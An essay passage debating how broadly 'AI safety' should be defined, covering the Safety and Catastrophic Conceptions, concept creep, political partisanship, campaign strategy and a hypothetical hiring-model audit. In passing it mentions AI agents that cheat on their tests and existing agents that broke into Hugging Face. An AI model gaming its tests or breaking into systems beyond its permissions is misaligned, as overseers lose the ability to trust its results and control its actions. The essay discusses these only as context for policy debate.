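One objection to the Safety Conception is that it includes everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that much of AI ethics isn't about reducing harm. Some researchers study who may legitimately hold power, or seek justice for people an AI system has already harmed. Others want AI to improve people's lives, for example through new forms of political representation. None of this work would count as AI safety unless it also aimed to reduce harm.

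The other objection is that a broadly defined field would do less work on catastrophes. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority. The community in the Safe Scenario would still put it first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, but they offer no calculation, and the earlier estimates of expected lives saved show how hard that calculation would be.

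This reply depends on the weakest step in the argument, the comparison of the imaginary communities. Someone who can reliably pick the best projects will do at least as well with a complete list as with part of it. But a definition only determines which projects are on the list, and doesn't make anyone better at ranking them.

In a hypothetical example, a funder can pay for 20 projects and gets plenty of applications on bias and on biological misuse. A good bias project prevents 10 units of harm, a good misuse project prevents 30, and a bad project of either kind prevents none. Specialist panels pick good projects 90% of the time, while a general panel, which has to judge both subjects, does so 70% of the time.

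| How the funder chooses | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Two specialist panels, with ten grants each | (10 × 0.9 × 10) + (10 × 0.9 × 30) = 360 |
| A general panel that spends everything on misuse | 20 × 0.7 × 30 = 420 |
| A general panel that spends everything on bias | 20 × 0.7 × 10 = 140 |

The general panel prevents more harm than the specialists if it correctly judges which subject matters more, but it has to judge correctly about 79% of the time to beat them on average. If good misuse projects prevented only 15 units of harm each, the specialists would prevent 225 units and the general panel 210, even if the panel always chose the right subject.

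A wide field can still have specialist panels, just as medicine includes both cardiologists and psychiatrists, so the example doesn't refute the Safety Conception. It does show that a wide definition won't necessarily reduce more harm. It also counts against disbanding specialist teams, unless people learn enough from working together to make up for the lost expertise.

The comparison also leaves out everyone outside the AI safety community. If AI safety researchers stop working on bias but AI ethics researchers do the same work with separate funding, the total harm needn't increase. It might increase if governments consulted only AI safety researchers. This is a reasonable worry in the UK, where bias is no longer part of the AI institute's focus.

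The Catastrophic Conception restricts AI safety to catastrophic harm and to future systems. A definition by scale needs only the first restriction. OpenAI applies its severity threshold to models it is about to release, and existing agents have broken into Hugging Face. Researchers can study those agents without assuming anything about distant successors, so the point about gatekeeping is much weaker against a definition by scale alone. But such a definition would still exclude many smaller harms, which is the more important part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint.

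### The case for a narrow definition

In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) collected several arguments for keeping the term narrow. Yudkowsky told him that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute recommended that people name the specific thing that worries them, such as deepfakes.

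Precise names help when different problems require different skills. A virologist, for example, may be unable to tell whether a hiring test is lawful. Precise names also make priorities easier to check. If "safety" covers everything, a company could stop its work on loss of control, hire more content moderators and truthfully report that it had increased its spending on safety. It could also stop its work on bias, spend more on loss of control and report the same increase.

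Albergotti compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check product safety and cut carbon emissions, which is more than any agency could do well.

This is a good argument for dividing the work, but it doesn't support dividing it by scale. OSHA's job depends on the kind of harm, so a fall that injures one worker is as much its concern as an explosion that kills hundreds. The division is also tolerable only because other agencies deal with discrimination and pollution. Some AI harms have no such agency, especially those that many companies' products cause together.

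Safety science, the older discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, also defines safety by the kind of harm. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the field's usual definition, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has since expanded through *concept creep*, the gradual widening of ideas about harm.

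The psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced the term "concept creep", used bullying as an example. In the 1970s, bullying meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It later came to include milder acts, such as unrepeated ones, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and acts in new settings, such as workplaces and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep. Fearnley and Habli think AI safety has crept vertically to include effects on mental wellbeing and horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk.

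Yudkowsky therefore can't defend his use of the word just by appealing to its older meaning, because existential risk is also on their list of additions. He could reply that killing everyone is obviously a harm to human health, so his use extends the word's meaning much less than including unfair loans does. That seems right, but it again limits safety by the kind of harm rather than its scale, so a car that kills one person is unsafe on this definition.

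Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good overall. Widening an idea of harm can help people recognise suffering they used to overlook, but it can also make the worst cases seem less serious.

### The fear that safety would become partisan

Albergotti's article also contains a political argument. In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what AI safety should include. One attendee worried that conservatives would see AI safety as "woke AI" if it covered content moderation as well as bioweapons. Google's Gemini had recently generated images of America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such incidents would discredit safety work in general.

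The fear now looks partly justified. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice president, J.D. Vance, said "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", according to *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, a newsletter essay. Within months, the British and US governments had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Lutnick's complaint about censorship also suggests that American officials associated safety with content moderation.

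But we can't tell whether the wide definition caused this. Vance contrasted safety with opportunity, and a government that wanted less regulation might have disliked the word "safety" even if it had referred only to bioweapons. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a "tech right" that plays down concerns about safety and security and opposes regulation partly because it could help China overtake the United States. Other supporters of President Trump distrust the large AI companies. The disagreement between these groups has little to do with diversity in image generators, so a narrower definition of safety probably wouldn't have prevented it.

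Some people on each side suspect the other side's motives. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers wanted to broaden the word "safety" to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that safety had always had a broad meaning and that others were now trying to narrow it. She cited the UK's institute, which in her view had reduced safety to technical problems with future systems.

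Each of them can find support in the history. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues included small accidents in AI safety, but according to Albergotti, people who studied bias or surveillance long saw their field as separate. The meaning is still changing. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an AI researcher recalls a colleague who said he did "just" alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the colleague might have said the opposite five years earlier. Past usage is therefore unlikely to settle what "safety" should mean now.

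### Who decides what counts as safe

Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had criticised the narrow view in *Science* in July 2023. Their article is sociotechnical criticism, which considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In the passage that Albergotti quotes, Nelson argues that, if nobody stops them, companies and others use advanced technology to pursue power and profit "at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy". On this view, making AI safe includes protecting those values.

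This raises the question of who decides which harms matter. A committee made up only of engineers from AI companies could adopt the Safety Conception and still give little weight to harms its members never experience. Prospect makes a similar point about the panic of autumn 2026, objecting less to any particular estimate of the risk than to the industry's ability to set the terms of the debate.

Some sociotechnical critics would also find the Safety Conception too narrow. Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI system to time every movement its workers make. The system is accurate, treats all groups alike and injures nobody. But the company knows exactly how fast each person can work, and the workers have lost much of their power to negotiate. A safety audit might find nothing wrong, and the company could advertise the system as safe.

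Harding and Kirk-Giannini could count the loss of bargaining power as a harm, since their list includes economic harm. But they accept that safety research generally assumes that researchers know which outcomes are harmful and can measure them. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside their definition. In the warehouse, workers and managers may disagree about whether the new balance of power is a harm, and better measurement won't resolve that disagreement.

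Even if AI safety expanded to include bias, privacy and misinformation, it shouldn't replace AI ethics. A government that merged the two fields under the name of safety could lose some of the people who ask whether anyone should use a system at all.

### Positions between wide and narrow

Philosophers distinguish a general *concept*, such as justice, from particular *conceptions* of it, which may conflict. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) applies this distinction to AI safety. Some critics attack a group of futurist philosophies, including effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. According to the paper, these ideas belong to one conception of AI safety, so people can reject them without rejecting the field. The paper also argues that critics should acknowledge good faith and give the people they criticise a way to redeem themselves.

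Harding and Kirk-Giannini look for the best conception of AI safety, whereas this approach allows several. That may make arguments less bitter, but a funder still has to choose a working definition before deciding whether an application is eligible.

*The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* describes harmful uses such as fake intimate images and addictive apps as serious, but proposes calling the effort to stop them "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety". This would satisfy Yudkowsky's wish for separate names. It would help the people harmed only if work on responsible AI also had money and influence.

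In addition to comparing what the two fields publish, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which people in AI safety and AI ethics deal with their disagreements:

| Mode | What people do | Possible benefit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Careful criticism can expose hidden assumptions | Personal attacks put off newcomers and crowd out mixed or uncertain views |
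| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement, often by insisting on technical work | Less friction in the short term | Caricatures of each side survive |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences or divide the work without discussing how the parts fit together | Both groups stay visible | Problems that involve both fields fall between them |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements openly and work together on selected problems | Joint tests, standards and policy proposals | It isn't always feasible or desirable |

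Giving separate problems separate names would probably lead to compartmentalised coexistence between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this can also make one field rediscover what the other already knows. They prefer critical bridging, and in particular bridging *problems*, where researchers look for problems the fields share before trying to unite the communities or reconcile their moral views. For example, two people can test a hiring model together even if they disagree about the probability of extinction.

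This is sensible, but the four modes are only a classification. They don't establish whether joint projects produce better research than a clean division of labour, and the two fields may sometimes be using the same name for different problems. Researchers could study whether joint projects do better by comparing them with similar projects that stayed within one field.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the size of a risk as a separate question from which field should deal with it. In October 2026, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they agreed with many safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations,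 most of which governments never carried out.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating the biological dangers of AI as "AI safety" problems to be solved with methods such as alignment. They see AI as amplifying risks that already existed. If they are right, the scale of a possible pandemic is a good reason to spend money on the threat, but much of that money should go to public health.

This argument is convincing for pandemics, because vaccines and better ventilation protect people whether or not an attacker used AI. It is less convincing for agents that cheat on their tests. Computer-security experts can limit the damage these agents do, but someone also has to find out why they cheat and train them differently.

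### A broad or a narrow movement

People who campaign for AI safety also have to choose which causes to include. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, argues that the movement needs ordinary people and should therefore take up worries such as job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent safety experts had named insularity as one of their community's main mistakes.

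Campaigners have historically feared that everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. Transformer suggests the opposite may happen, because people who are angry about their jobs may listen to warnings about losing control of AI. This is plausible, but a small protest is weak evidence for it. Demonstrations about AI and jobs might have been small too, and people who joined because of jobs could leave once their jobs were protected.

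*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety campaigners should stay out of unrelated politics. It imagines an astronomer who warns on television that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, but who keeps posting about zoning reform. Viewers would start to doubt that she believed her own warning. The essay accepts that campaigners have to discuss licensing, treaties and the regulation of computing power, but it opposes "hobby politics", such as comments on immigration or the Middle East. It recommends that safety organisations avoid endorsements and look for allies in both parties.

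The essay cites climate change as a warning, because the issue became partisan even though almost everyone has a reason to want a habitable planet. It attributes this to industries that stood to lose money, solutions that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who took up many unrelated causes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some AI activists draw the opposite lesson and want to copy the climate movement's broad public appeal.

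Biased hiring isn't clearly a second cause in the essay's sense, since it is a harm from AI that a law on AI could address. The essay mainly argues against adding causes such as zoning reform. But in a reply to a reader, its author contrasts something that "might end the world" with various nasty things that society will have to deal with, so the author would probably keep the two campaigns separate.

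In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht suggests that different safety groups could make different arguments to different allies. One group might present AI as a matter of crime and security, while another worked with people who care about labour policy. No group would have to believe in every cause, and a failure in one campaign would do less damage to the others. But opponents could still treat the groups as one movement, particularly if they shared donors.

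A movement doesn't need the same boundaries as a research field. Campaigners can form an alliance over jobs and extinction even if different researchers study the two issues, and researchers can work together without supporting the same laws.

### One audit under four definitions

Suppose thousands of employers in one country use the same hiring model, and a university team wants to audit it. The team will send the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and check whether the same qualified people are rejected everywhere. The likely results depend on the definition of AI safety:

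| Definition | Is the audit AI safety research? | Who might fund it | Who might review it | Who might act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Yes, if it aims to reduce harm | Funders of AI safety or AI ethics | Experts on fairness and on testing models, together | Employment regulators and an AI safety institute |
| Catastrophic Conception | No, unless the team can connect it to future catastrophes | Funders of work on fairness, or a public research agency | Mainly AI ethics researchers | Employment regulators, courts and employers |
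| Critch and Russell's societal-scale harm | Probably, because the harm could be widespread | A safety funder that accepts gradual harms | Experts on fairness and on how systems interact | A regulator that can compare many employers |
| Safety science, as Fearnley and Habli describe it | Probably not, because a lost job isn't in itself harm to health, property or the environment | Funders of research on work or civil rights | Specialists in employment | Employment regulators |

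The definition matters most for funding. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the team could argue that studying correlated errors in hiring helps us understand correlated failures in more dangerous systems. That might be true, but the team would have an incentive to exaggerate the connection. Under the Safety Conception, the team could describe the audit honestly, but it would compete for money with projects on biological weapons and might well lose.

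AI companies and nonprofits increasingly do safety research because they have more resources than universities and can move faster, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Counting the audit as safety research might give the team access to these organizations' money and computing power. But it could also compromise review, and the team would need strong guarantees of independence if the company that sold the hiring model also paid for the audit or chose the reviewers.

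The definition affects who acts less, because a law against discrimination in hiring applies whether researchers call the study safety or ethics. An AI safety institute could still help if it had the staff and access to examine the model directly, but the British institute's current remit would discourage it from doing so.

The definition may also change the audit. A team that wanted to show harm to society would follow rejected applicants for years to see whether they stayed unemployed. A team that wanted to reduce bias would look for differences between groups and test ways to remove them. If the aim was justice for people the model had already rejected, the team would need to identify them and help them appeal. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, that last project might not be AI safety research at all, even if it used the same data.
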